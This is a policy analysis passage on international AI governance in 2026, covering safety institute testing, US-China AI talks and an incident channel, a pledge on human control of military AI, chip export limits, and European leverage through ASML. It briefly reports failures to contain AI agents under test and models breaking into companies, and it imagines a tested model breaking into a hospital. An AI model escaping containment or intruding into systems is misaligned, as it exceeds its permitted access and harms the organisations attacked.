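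The national testing institutes have done more practical work. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan, formed a network in November 2024 and have since tested models together. China, India and the UAE were not among them. Germany decided in June 2026 to found its own institute, according to LawAI. Britain's institute, AISI, works with its American counterpart on technical practices, but *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026) says the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. The paper also warns that risks now arise earlier, while developers are still building a model.

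Testers create some of these risks themselves. In the summer of 2026, Britain's institute was among the organisations that disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI's account of an August meeting. Any agreement that sends unreleased models to more governments for testing will need common rules for keeping them isolated.

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called them a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use that term. The Chinese text doesn't use the term. Berkowitz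 adds that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

The channel between the American and Chinese governments could still be valuable, even if they agreed on nothing else. If an American model under test broke into a Chinese hospital, as models have broken into American companies, officials in Washington could use the channel to explain quickly that it was an accident. This would require no inspectors, and neither side would have to give up any capability.

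Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a more specific result, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports two versions of it from him. One is that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other is that no "major military operation" should start without a human.

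The first promise would cover a drone choosing a single truck, but the second might not. Bessent was speaking in a CNBC interview, so neither wording is necessarily the one the two leaders agreed on. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Checking it would be very hard in any case, because an army that recorded an officer's approval of each strike would be unlikely to show those records to its main rival.

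In the week of the summit, the Commerce Department also tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented abroad. Some people see such pressure as part of the negotiation. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to use the threat of "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Bessent's account suggests a limit to that threat. He said China had ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own, though he thinks it is many years behind. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

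### Von der Leyen's pledge and European leverage

In September 2026, slowing AI down briefly dominated the debate. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed alongside the risk to humanity. That month, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen pledged that Europe would help shape the AI race, and members of the European Parliament had mixed reactions. Sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026).

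The sceptics are right about development. The Commission has power over what companies sell in Europe, but it can't send inspectors to a training run in California, and the unreported incidents suggest it can't count on hearing about accidents either. The pledge is more realistic for releases, since few developers will give up such a large market.

Europe's other source of power is ASML, which makes machines for manufacturing chips. Winter-Levy and colleagues consider such positions in the supply chain valuable in almost every future they examine, and most valuable in those where AI threatens middle powers most. They cite Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a bet that succeeded decades later. South Korea has a similar position in the fast memory that AI chips need.

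This leverage is difficult to use. If the Dutch government stopped ASML's exports to Taiwan, it would also cut off the chips for Europe's own gigafactories, and Washington could retaliate in many other areas. The leverage works better as a deterrent to disputes, but its record in 2026 was mixed. India, which has no comparable chokepoint, got a promise of continued access to American models, and the EU did not.

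Some governments could instead pool their money and build a frontier model together, as Leicht proposes. For an arms agreement, one joint laboratory is better than ten national ones because inspectors have fewer sites to visit and negotiators have fewer parties to persuade. But the joint laboratory would still add a competitor to a race that others are trying to slow down. The partners would also need to agree on who can switch the model off, or they would recreate among themselves the dependence they wanted to escape.

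### What to negotiate first

People who want to limit frontier AI development have a strong argument for starting with compute. A limit on training takes effect before any release, and chips are the only part of the process that outsiders can count. If two governments that together held most of the world's computing capacity agreed on a limit, other countries would struggle to overtake them. The best evidence for this view would be a trial in a real data centre in which a developer secretly ran a forbidden training job and foreign inspectors found it without seeing the weights. A frontier model trained on a few hundred chips would be strong evidence against it.

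Advocates of leverage and pooled development reply that middle powers won't get a fair agreement just by asking for one. They argue that the two leading states can restrict AI in ways that suit themselves, as allies learned in June, and have to consult only countries with something to withhold. This view would be much stronger if a middle power used its place in the supply chain to get a written guarantee of access and the guarantee survived a dispute, but so far the promises have been revocable.

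Shared release standards would offer less than agreements on chips or weights, but they are probably the most achievable. AI safety institutes already exist, companies let some of them test models, and nobody would have to open a data centre to a rival. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing before the most advanced models launch and for countries to align their tests. Microsoft sells AI around the world and would save money by passing one test instead of many, but shared testing would also spare small countries the cost of examiners they can't afford.

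These standards wouldn't cover secret military systems or a laboratory that never releases its best model. Work on them could still train the people and settle the measurements that a later agreement on compute would need. The approach will have worked if a government accepts a foreign institute's report in place of its own review. The evidence would be stronger if institutes in two rival countries tested the same model separately and got the same result.
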